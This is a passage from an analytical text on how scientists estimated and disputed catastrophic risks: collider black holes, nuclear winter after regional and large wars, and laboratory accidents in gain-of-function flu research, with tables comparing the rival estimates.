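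The LHC began colliding protons in late 2009 and has run at 13.6 TeV since 2022. Between 2015 and 2018 alone it produced about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> collisions. By the reasoning used for the lorry and the bridge, that many harmless collisions put an upper bound of about 2 × 10<sup>−16</sup> on the risk per collision. This bound offers little reassurance, because even if the true risk were 10<sup>−17</sup>, another run with as many collisions would have a 15 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The record is also subject to the bias that Tegmark and Bostrom described, and it could not yet reveal a black hole that takes thousands of years to grow.

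Detector data are better evidence. Under Giddings and Mangano's assumptions, a 14 TeV collider can make black holes only if gravity becomes strong below about 4.7 TeV. By 2021 the ATLAS experiment at the LHC had ruled out values below roughly 11 TeV for two extra dimensions and 6 TeV for six, if those dimensions are not warped. In those cases the LHC cannot make black holes, whether or not they would evaporate. The STAR experiment at RHIC searched 61 million of the most violent gold collisions for strangelets and found none.

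### The next collider

A more powerful collider needs a new safety argument, because fewer cosmic rays match its energy. In 2016 Anton Sokolov and Maxim Pshirkov repeated the analysis of stable black holes for a proposed 100 TeV collider. They recalculated how many black holes the Earth would trap and what would happen to white dwarfs and neutron stars, and extended the limits to higher energies. They ruled out the production of stable charged black holes, a narrower conclusion than Giddings and Mangano had reached for the LHC.

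The leading candidate for such a machine is CERN's Future Circular Collider, a ring of about 91 kilometres near Geneva. According to the feasibility study CERN published in March 2025, the ring would collide electrons and positrons from the 2040s, at energies far below the LHC's, and protons at about 85 TeV from the 2070s. CERN does not appear to have published a safety review of the proton stage comparable to its 2008 review of the LHC.

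An 85 TeV collider will need its own safety review because cosmic rays reach the equivalent energy much less often. To match a 14 TeV collision, a cosmic-ray proton must carry about 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts. To match 85 TeV it must carry 37 times as much, and such protons are more than a thousand times rarer. An iron nucleus would need about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> electronvolts, which is close to the highest energy ever recorded. If the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, collisions equivalent to 85 TeV may have occurred naturally far less often than those equivalent to the LHC's. The theoretical reasons for expecting black holes to evaporate are unchanged, and the first collision is decades away, which leaves time to complete the review and agree on an acceptable limit on risk.

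### Dates for collider dangers

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Raised | 1983 for vacuum decay, by Hut and Rees; July 1999 in public, for strangelets and black holes at RHIC |
| First quantified | 1983 for vacuum decay; autumn 1999 for strangelets; 2008 for stable black holes |
| Settled | 1983 for vacuum decay, with the correction for survivors in 2005; by 2000 for strangelets at RHIC, on theory more than on observation; 2008 to 2009 for black holes at the LHC |
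| Time to settlement | Almost none for vacuum decay; about a year for strangelets; seven or eight years for black holes, counted from the predictions of 2001 |
| Reopened | In part by each new energy range: for the LHC from 2001, and for a 100 TeV collider in 2016. The proton stage of the Future Circular Collider still lacks a full review |

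## Nuclear winter: why the estimates still differ, 2006 to 2026

Research on nuclear winter resumed in 2006, this time on a much smaller war. Brian Toon, who had co-written the TTAPS paper, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, worked with colleagues to study a war between India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In their scenario, each side explodes 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. The total is 1.5 megatons, compared with 5,000 in the TTAPS baseline.

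Climate models were also much better than in the 1980s, when simulations usually covered weeks or months and represented the stratosphere crudely. Twenty years later, a model could simulate a decade of soot moving through the whole stratosphere and the oceans' response to it.

### A hundred small bombs

Toon and his colleagues had little data on what South Asian cities contained. As Hess (2020) explains in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, they estimated the fuel from population density, using figures for richer countries, and then halved the result. They assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that rain would remove a fifth of the soot. This left about 5 Tg of soot, so the fires would have to produce 6.25 Tg, or 4.8 kilograms per square metre burned.

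In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) put the 5 Tg of soot into a climate model. In the model, the Earth's average surface temperature fell by about 1.25 °C for several years and was still about 0.5 °C below normal after ten. Rainfall also dropped. Strong subtropical sunlight lifted the soot high into the stratosphere. By the optical-depth formula used earlier, 5 Tg spread over the whole planet would block about 7 per cent of the light from an overhead Sun. Losing that much light for several years cools the oceans, though losing it for a week would matter little.

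*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment with a model that reaches from the ground to the edge of space. The soot took 8.7 years to fall to 37 per cent of its starting amount, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. At that rate, 32 per cent would remain after ten years, rather than 8 to 21 per cent. In the simulation, average surface temperatures were the coldest in a thousand years, and frost shortened the growing season by up to 40 days in some farming regions. Temperatures stayed low for more than two decades because the upper ocean had cooled.

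The hot soot also sped up reactions that destroy ozone, and Mills and colleagues calculated losses of 20 to 50 per cent over populated areas. The estimates are still changing. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* that a 2021 simulation of the 5 Tg war found a global ozone loss of about 25 per cent, and that a 2025 simulation that added chlorine and bromine from burning cities found about 40 per cent. All these studies assumed the same 5 Tg of soot.

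### Los Alamos simulates the fire

None of these groups had simulated a burning city. Mills and colleagues placed the soot about 9 to 13.5 kilometres up, based on simulations of the smoke over Hamburg in the Second World War and over a Canadian forest fire in 2001. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fireball, the ignition and spread of the fire, and the rise of the smoke. They then ran the same global climate model that Mills's group had used.

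In the simulations by Reisner and colleagues, 100 fires made about 3.7 Tg of soot, not much less than 5 Tg, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. Most was below 9 kilometres, and rain washed out 78 per cent of the soot below that height within two months. In the simulations by Mills and colleagues, 60 to 70 per cent of the soot had entered the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. Reisner and colleagues found small effects on global temperature that lasted no more than five years, and no nuclear winter.

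They also ran their climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed where the earlier studies had put it, and got similar results. So the two groups largely agreed about how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagreed about whether the fires could lift it that high.

### Four objections and a reply

In a 2019 comment, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected mainly to the target. Reisner's team worked at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, and had been reluctant to pick a foreign city, so it used a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia. Robock and his co-authors calculated that the 13 square kilometres around the explosion held only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The 5 Tg estimate requires more than three times that weight of soot from each square metre, so the suburb could not have produced that result even if all its fuel had turned to soot.

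The average fuel load over the full 100 square kilometres of the simulation was higher, at 9.1 kilograms per square metre. By a rule based on wartime fires, a firestorm, in which many fires merge into one column of rising air, needs at least 40 kilograms per square metre. Toon's estimates for the 50 most important urban targets in India and Pakistan ranged from 126 to 945 kilograms per square metre.

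The critics also objected to the dry, stable air that Reisner's team had assumed. In moist air, water vapour condenses as smoke rises, and the heat this releases pushes the smoke higher. They thought the simulated winds were too strong for a firestorm, and pointed out that the simulation covered 40 minutes, whereas Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for many hours.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues conceded that they had not produced a firestorm, as their winds of 2.4 metres a second were below the firestorm limit. They also conceded that the effect of condensation needed more research, but noted that it could also cause rain, which would remove soot. They defended the short simulation by arguing that paper and other light fuels burn first and send up most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere.

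They ran new simulations to answer the objection about fuel. Raising the fuel load from 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre about doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 kilograms increased the soot only about sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They also argued that a firestorm was unlikely in South Asian cities, where rubble from collapsed concrete buildings would smother the flames.

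Hiroshima had mostly wooden buildings, so it is weak evidence about a city of concrete. Nagasaki did not produce a firestorm, probably because of its hills. A calculation that assumes 100 firestorms from 100 bombs may therefore overstate the soot even if its fuel estimates are right. But a suburb of Atlanta is no better a model of central Karachi than Hiroshima is, and the amount of soot also depends on what the concrete buildings contain.

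Reisner and colleagues presented part of their work as an upper bound because they had assumed that all the burned carbon became soot, which they thought overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. But they had combined that assumption with little fuel and dry air, so it was not a full bounding argument. Multiplying 3.7 Tg by six, for the highest fuel load, gives about 22 Tg of soot, more than four times the 5 Tg that Toon and Robock had feared. If the true amount is 10 to 100 times smaller, it is between 0.2 and 2.2 Tg. The bound does not rule out 5 Tg, so the argument against nuclear winter depends on less certain claims about how cities burn and how high their smoke rises.

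### Why fuel matters twice

A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, varied the amount of fuel. Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated the smoke plumes in a weather model and fed the results into a global climate model. With 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, the soot soon left the lower atmosphere and had no effect on the global climate. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 simultaneous fires resembling historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. The soot affected sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. ZME Science reports cooling of 1 to 1.5 °C.

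| | Mills and colleagues, 2014 | Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | Wagman and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 100 bombs of 15 kilotons | The same | The same |
| Fuel per square metre | Estimated from the population of Indian and Pakistani cities | 1.4 kg near the explosion, 9.1 kg on average | 10 or 160 kg burned |
| Fire | Not simulated | Simulated for 40 minutes in dry air | Smoke plume simulated for several atmospheric conditions |
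| Soot | 5 Tg | 3.7 Tg | Rises with the fuel |
| Height | Set at 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km | Lower atmosphere at 10 kg, stratosphere at 160 kg |
| Effect on climate | Coldest in 1,000 years; lasts over two decades | Small; up to five years | None at 10 kg; about four years at 160 kg |

Most of the difference between the first two columns comes from the height of the soot, since the amounts are within a factor of 1.4 of each other. The height depends largely on how much fuel burns in a given area and how quickly. More fuel makes more soot and releases more heat, which carries the soot higher. An error in the fuel load therefore causes an error in the same direction in the share of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere, even though the two are separate factors in the product formula for soot injection.

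The Livermore result is also evidence against explaining the dispute by the scientists' employers alone. Livermore is a weapons laboratory too, and its scientists found that a regional war might or might not cool the planet, depending on the fuel.

Moisture may be just as important. "Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere", a 2022 study by Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps, found that the plumes need the heat released by condensing water to rise that high. This supports Robock's objection to the dry air in the Los Alamos simulation, but it doesn't show that South Asian cities would have firestorms. According to Hess, by late 2019 Reisner had also simulated 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago without producing a firestorm.

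### Evidence from forest fires

Two outbreaks of large wildfires have since tested part of the theory. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia sent smoke into the stratosphere. Pengfei Yu, Toon, Robock and others reported in *Science* in 2019 that the smoke rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, as sunlight heated its soot, and that satellites could detect it for more than eight months. Fires in Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent up more smoke, and Sergey Khaykin and colleagues tracked one cloud of it to about 35 kilometres.

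These observations are good evidence that smoke containing soot can lift itself once it is near the stratosphere. Before 2017, the evidence for this came mainly from calculations. The high, long-lived soot layer in Mills's simulations depends on the same process.

Wildfires are much weaker evidence about whether a burning city would send its smoke into the stratosphere. A wildfire usually advances as a line of flame through wood and leaves, whereas a nuclear explosion would ignite buildings over a wide area at once. The smoke is also different. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, cite an estimate that the Australian fires put 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, of which only 2.5 per cent was black carbon. That is about 0.02 Tg, less than one two-hundredth of the 5 Tg assumed for the regional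 war.

Most of the rest was organic carbon. City fires burn with less oxygen and should make a larger share of black carbon, so their smoke would rise faster. Yu and colleagues found that the Canadian smoke lasted 40 per cent less time than a standard model predicted, because reactions in the stratosphere destroyed organic carbon. City smoke might last longer because it contains less organic carbon. Reisner and colleagues cited large forest fires and volcanic eruptions to support their conclusion. Both sides can cite wildfires because some put smoke into the stratosphere and most do not.

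### A large war and the famine after it

For a war between the United States and Russia, most recent studies assume 150 Tg of soot. In 2019 Joshua Coupe, Bardeen, Robock and Toon put that amount into two climate models, and both produced summer temperatures below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. There is little dispute about the cooling if 150 Tg reaches the upper atmosphere, but how much soot would get there is uncertain. In 1990 Turco and colleagues thought anything from 20 to 290 Tg was plausible for a war with much larger arsenals.

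In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Robock and others combined these climate results with models of crops and fisheries to estimate famine. The table shows how many people, out of about 6.7 billion, would have no food by the end of the second year.

| Soot | War | People without food |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 255 million |
| 47 Tg | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 2.5 billion |
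| 150 Tg | United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 5.3 billion |

To get these figures, Xia and her colleagues divided each country's remaining food by 1,911 kilocalories a day, the least a person needs, to find how many people it could feed. They counted everyone else as starving. They assumed that international trade in food would stop and that people would eat half of the crops now fed to livestock. They also assumed that farmers would not change crops or move them to warmer regions.

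The assumption about trade can by itself determine whether a study predicts a famine. Suppose two countries have 100 million people each, and each person needs 1,911 kilocalories a day to survive. After the war, one country produces 2,400 kilocalories per person a day and the other 1,600. Without trade, the second country can feed only 84 per cent of its people (1,600 ÷ 1,911), and 16 million starve. If the two countries shared their food equally, everyone would have 2,000 kilocalories a day and nobody would starve.

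Morgan Rivers, David Denkenberger and colleagues argued in 2024 that continued trade and rapid changes in food production, such as moving crops and growing foods that need little sunlight, could greatly reduce the famine, even after 150 Tg of soot. That would require cooperation that is hard to count on after a nuclear war. Xia's estimates also leave out some factors that would make the famine worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser and damage to crops from ultraviolet light. They are best read as estimates of how many people the food supply could not support under fixed rules, because forecasting deaths would also require predicting what governments and farmers would do.

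### The National Academies report of 2025

The US Congress asked the National Academies for an independent review, which they published in June 2025. The committee described four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that countries would use about half their weapons and keep the rest in reserve, whereas some earlier studies had assumed they would use them all. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, Xia's 150 Tg of soot for 4,400 weapons would become 68 Tg for 2,000. This is only a rough guide, because a war fought mainly against missile silos would burn much less than one fought against cities.

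The committee examined each step from the explosions to their effects on society to find which were least certain. It judged the climate response to be relatively well understood. It found the greatest uncertainties near the start, in fire and emissions, and near the end, in the effects on ecosystems and society. The uncertainties about fire and emissions included how rubble burns, how much fuel modern cities contain and how much soot it makes. The effects on ecosystems and society were uncertain because they depend on human behaviour.

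The committee mainly recommended a series of model comparisons, in which several groups run their models with the same inputs, so that any remaining differences must come from the models. Climate scientists have long done this for global warming. The committee wanted a separate comparison for each step, including fires, smoke plumes and crops, with the range of results from one used as input to the next. This is a sensible response to the Los Alamos dispute, in which the two sides used different targets, weather and treatments of the fire all at once.

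The report has weaknesses as a guide to the risk. The committee did no modelling and did not connect its scenarios to outcomes, so a government cannot learn from the report what 400 warheads would do to harvests. The committee left out radioactive fallout because Congress had not included it. It reviewed computer models of fire emissions in a first phase that required classified information, so outsiders cannot easily check that part of the work. The committee called its list of recommendations "daunting" but did not rank them.

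Its statement that uncertainty always grows along the chain is also too strong. The committee noted that the loss of sunlight can level off when smoke is very thick. At an optical depth of 3, only 5 per cent of direct light from overhead gets through, and at a depth of 6 only 0.25 per cent. Harvests would fail in either case, so a twofold uncertainty about that much soot would matter little in practice. In a small war, a twofold difference in the amount of soot might determine whether crops fail at all.

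### New models and the United Nations panel

A Canadian study from December 2025 suggests that even the climate response is less certain than it seemed. Cheung and colleagues used a model not previously applied to nuclear war to simulate the release of between 12 and 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia in January. The soot that rose above about 15 kilometres fell to 37 per cent of its peak in roughly three and a half years, less than half the time that Mills and colleagues had found. With 12 Tg, the Earth's surface cooled at first, then became about 0.4 °C warmer than normal in the first northern summer, apparently because the hot soot layer radiated heat downwards. In years 6 to 15 it averaged only 0.17 °C cooler than normal, whereas Robock and colleagues had found a cooling of 0.5 °C after ten years with less than half as much soot.

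The two results are not directly comparable. Cheung and colleagues injected the soot in winter and further north, where there was less sunlight to lift it. Their model also represents the stratosphere coarsely and became unstable above about 40 Tg. They found that doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg put more than two and a half times as much soot above 15 kilometres, because thicker soot lifts itself more effectively. They called for other groups to test the same cases. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full set of comparisons that the National Academies recommended.

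The United Nations has begun its own assessment, its first on the climatic effects of nuclear war since 1988. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (UNODA), the General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists on 24 December 2024. The panel is to study physical and social effects over periods from days to decades, including the radiological effects that the National Academies left out. It first met in September 2025 and held a public consultation in New York in April 2026. In November 2026, Pugwash (2026), an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, still described the panel's work as under way. The panel's report is due in 2027.

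The panel may be accused of advocacy, as TTAPS was. After its first meeting, co-deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. Even Xia's worst case leaves more than a billion people with food. The other 20 members may conclude otherwise, but critics could use his remark to dismiss the report if it finds a serious danger.

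### Has the spread narrowed since 1985?

The estimates from the mid-1980s and those from today mostly concern different wars, so only the ratio of the highest to the lowest can be compared between the two periods. The older figures in the table come from the National Research Council. For the regional war, the highest estimate compared here is 5 Tg of soot. The Los Alamos simulation gave 3.7 Tg, but if Reisner and colleagues were right that this was 10 to 100 times too high, their realistic value would be about 0.04 to 0.4 Tg.

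| | Mid-1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| War | 6,500 megatons | 1.5 megatons |
| Lowest amount | 20 Tg of smoke | 0.04 to 0.4 Tg of soot |
| Highest amount | 650 Tg of smoke | 5 Tg of soot |
| Highest divided by lowest | About 33 | About 14 to 135 |

The older range comes from one committee and the newer one from two rival groups, so the ratios are only a rough comparison. They also leave out the disagreement about height, which makes the current spread even wider. They give no evidence that four decades of work have narrowed the spread.

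The estimates differ enough to affect decisions. A country far from South Asia that accepted the 5 Tg estimate would have good reason to store food for several bad harvests, while one that accepted the Los Alamos result would not. The stakes are less clear for a large war, since the explosions alone would be a catastrophe, but the amount of soot would still matter greatly to countries outside the war.

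Some work that could narrow the range of estimates has begun. Hess reported in 2020 that Los Alamos was testing whether modern building materials burn.

### Updated dates for nuclear winter

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Raised | 1982 for a large war; 2006 for a regional war |
| First quantified | 1982 for the loss of sunlight and 1983 for temperature; 2007 for a regional war |
| Settled | Still open in December 2026 |
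| Time to settlement | None; 44 years have passed since 1982, and about 20 since the first work on a regional war |
| Reopened | Not applicable, because the question never closed; research resumed in 2006, and Los Alamos disputed the height of the soot in 2018 |

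## Gain-of-function research: a dispute without an agreed risk figure, 2011 to 2026

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that occasionally infects people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread from person to person, but scientists worried that it might evolve to do so. Two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tried to find out whether it could. Each produced a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people because flu affects both similarly.

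The results caused alarm because the viruses might escape from a laboratory and because someone might use the published details to make a weapon. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave some details out. The board reversed its recommendation in March 2012, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

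In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. In February 2013 the US health department set seven conditions for funding the work again. Epstein considers the first the most important. It requires that the same virus could arise naturally. If it could not, the experiment protects nobody, because such a virus could cause an outbreak only by getting out of the laboratory.

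In 2014, accidents at the government's laboratories revived the dispute. Staff shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. These were supposed to be among the country's safest laboratories, though none of the accidents involved a modified pandemic virus. One group of scientists called for a halt until someone had assessed the risk quantitatively. Another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

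### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

The soot from a nuclear war is a product of several uncertain factors, and so is the death toll from a laboratory accident. A worker must catch the virus, the infection must spread beyond control, and the resulting pandemic must kill people. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby multiplied these factors in December 2014. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from US reports on the most strictly regulated pathogens. These listed four infections at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels, in 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). That is about 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start uncontrolled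 spread. The chance of a pandemic is therefore

0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected, the upper figure being close to the recorded death rate for H5N1. With seven billion people alive, the toll is

(24% to 38%) × 7 billion × (1% to 60%) ≈ 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths.

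Their article gives this range as 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure seems to be a slip, because their final result of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year requires a lower figure of 17 million. They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low.

Fouchier answered in January 2015 with a risk calculation for his own laboratory. His *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* lowers the estimated risk at every step to account for each safeguard.

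| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001%, with ten workers | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Both together, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 40 million |
| Share of the world infected | 24% to 38% | Lower; no figure | – |
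| Share of the infected who die | 1% to 60% | Lower; no figure | – |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 to 1.4 million | No figure | – |

Fouchier estimated that an infection would spread from his laboratory at most about once in 33 billion years, and he called the risk negligible. Multiplying his probabilities by his opponents' estimated death tolls gives between 0.00005 and 0.035 expected deaths per laboratory-year. He would have put that figure lower, because he thought that a virus adapted to ferrets would be less dangerous to people and that doctors had missed many mild cases of H5N1.

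The factor of 40 million comes from eight separate choices.

| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (none, so fewer than one instead of four) | 4 |
| Counts by worker, with 10 in his laboratory against an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and work in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 |
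| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine cuts a worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 |
| **All together** | **About 40 million** |

Fouchier had trial data for the effects of vaccination and drugs on infection. He admitted that nobody knew how much the cabinets and training helped, and assumed a factor of at least ten. In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called that factor arbitrary, made the same objection to his factor of 100 for quarantine, and thought that vaccination and drugs would reduce a worker's infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8. Removing the factors for quarantine and for cabinets and training, and replacing the 100 for vaccination and drugs with 8, shrinks the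 gap from 40 million to about 3,000. With the same death tolls, the expected number of deaths is between 0.6 and 450 per laboratory-year. Most of the gap therefore comes from three factors that nobody had measured in a laboratory like Fouchier's.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, neither is used for that infection, so together they cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten. Fouchier's figures give them a combined factor of 500. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review in which most laboratory infections had no identifiable cause, which suggests that many exposures do go unnoticed.

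Their own figure is only a rough guide to the risk at a laboratory like Fouchier's. They accepted that its extra precautions justified a somewhat lower estimate, but left impartial assessors to decide how much lower. Neither side was impartial, since Fouchier was judging his own laboratory and Lipsitch had already campaigned against the experiments.

### Why accident records do not decide

Fouchier emphasised that the American reports recorded no viral infections. But by the reasoning used for the lorry and the bridge, a record of zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a rate as high as 0.15 per cent, close to the 0.2 per cent that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. It is also consistent with Fouchier's rate of less than one in a million. Confirming his rate directly would take three million laboratory-years without an infection, or some 10,000 years at the roughly 292 laboratories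 the reports covered at a time.

The records also do not separate laboratory-years at biosafety level 3 from those at other levels, so dividing infections by the total understates the level-3 rate. Separate records from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases show three infections in 634,500 hours of level-3 work, or about 1 per cent per full-time worker per year. Using that rate, Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths per worker-year. Both sets of records cover many pathogens, some of which may infect workers more easily than others, so neither rate necessarily applies to a particular pathogen.

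The direction of the bias is uncertain too. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that many accidents go unreported, and that viruses had infected people in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan. Fouchier pointed to a decade of flu transmission studies with no recorded infection and more than a century of flu research with no recorded release. He acknowledged that some people blame a laboratory accident for the 1977 flu epidemic, but considered its cause unknown.

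The accidents of 2014 showed that his calculation was incomplete. In three of them, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated. Vaccinating workers and using sealed cabinets in the laboratory that sent the material could not protect people in the laboratory that received it.

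Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore applied Ord and colleagues' idea of argument error. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Fouchier's argument is wrong, and that the true risk of a pandemic is then 0.01 per cent, the low end of his opponents' range. The possibility of error alone adds a risk of one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times his highest figure. The 1 per cent is invented, as in the collider example. But the risk if the argument fails has some basis here, because people have measured how often laboratory workers catch dangerous pathogens.

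### What Gryphon could measure

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the eight-month study, which had three parts. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents, partly quantified the risk of theft and misuse, and assessed the benefits separately. For each kind of experiment, it estimated how much riskier the modified virus was than the natural one.

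NIH had also asked for the absolute risk of an accident. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Gryphon scientists Ritterson and Casagrande explained why they could not provide it. Human error dominated the risk. For example, they estimated that a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one study that measured human error in biological workplaces, and it covered animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took all their other error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

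They also found that the United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and did not even know how many high-containment laboratories it had. They proposed a reporting system like the one for aviation, and thought that $5 million a year for biosafety research and tracking would fill many of the gaps. That was about a tenth of 1 per cent of one institute's budget, so the data were missing largely because nobody had paid to collect them. Funding could not fill the equivalent gap for nuclear winter, because the decisive experiment would require burning a city.

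Knowing only the relative risk of an experiment is not enough to decide whether it should go ahead. Making a virus ten times more dangerous is a minor worry if the original risk is one in a trillion per year, but a serious one if it is one in a thousand. Ritterson and Casagrande acknowledged that without absolute figures, questions about acceptable risk remained unresolved. The process was also rushed. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, noted that critics had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and he commented only on the chapter about accidents.

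### What the experiments are for

Before 2011, some influenza experts doubted that H5N1 could cause a pandemic. Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale (2014), in *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?”*, argued that the ferret studies gave unequivocal evidence that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, and that people could prepare with better drugs, vaccines and surveillance. Defenders also reported practical uses for the experiments. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote that they had checked viruses from birds and patients against the changes seen in the experiments, and had sent teams to Cambodia partly because of the results. Other influenza researchers said the work helped them choose vaccine strains.

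Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody had shown that the experiments improved these decisions. Scientists had never identified a pandemic flu strain in advance, and the same genetic change can have different effects in different strains. The 2009 pandemic virus lacked one of the changes that experts regarded as a warning sign. Governments had been stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the experiments, and the two men saw no sign that the results had changed those plans.

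They also objected to comparing the research with doing nothing. The same money and staff could support other flu research or better vaccines, so only the extra benefit over those alternatives should count. Casadevall and colleagues disputed this, arguing that public fear of pandemic flu might bring in new money for both. That is possible, but it weakens the argument about cost without showing that the riskier experiments are worth their risk.

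Fouchier's claim that his viruses were probably mild in people also weakened the case for the benefits of his experiments. If only one in four strains that spread between ferrets is dangerous to people, the expected risk falls by three-quarters, but officials who use the experiments to decide which natural viruses to watch would be watching a harmless one three times out of four. Lipsitch and Inglesby used this example to argue that doubts about the ferret results reduce the benefits at least as much as the risks. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) found that spread between ferrets explained about two-thirds of the variation in spread between people across types of flu. This gives some support to the use of ferrets in surveillance, and also makes it harder to dismiss the danger of a virus that spreads between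 them.

The benefit needed to justify the research depends on which risk estimate is right. Natural flu pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, a yearly chance of about 3 per cent. If a laboratory pandemic would be as severe as a natural one, a laboratory with the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated would have to prevent between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the deaths from natural pandemics to offset its expected death toll. On Fouchier's figures, preventing about a billionth of them would be enough. Almost any benefit would justify the work if Fouchier is right, but nobody has demonstrated a benefit as large as Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate requires.

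### Review rules and few reviews

The pause on funding led to new rules in 2017, when the White House issued guidance in January and the health department adopted it in December and resumed funding. The rules followed the recommendations of the NSABB (2016), which had drawn on Gryphon's work and a separate ethical analysis. They covered any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that someone has made more transmissible or harmful and that is likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Among other things, a proposal needed a credible link to a future pandemic and benefits that justified the risk, and there could be no safer method that worked equally well.

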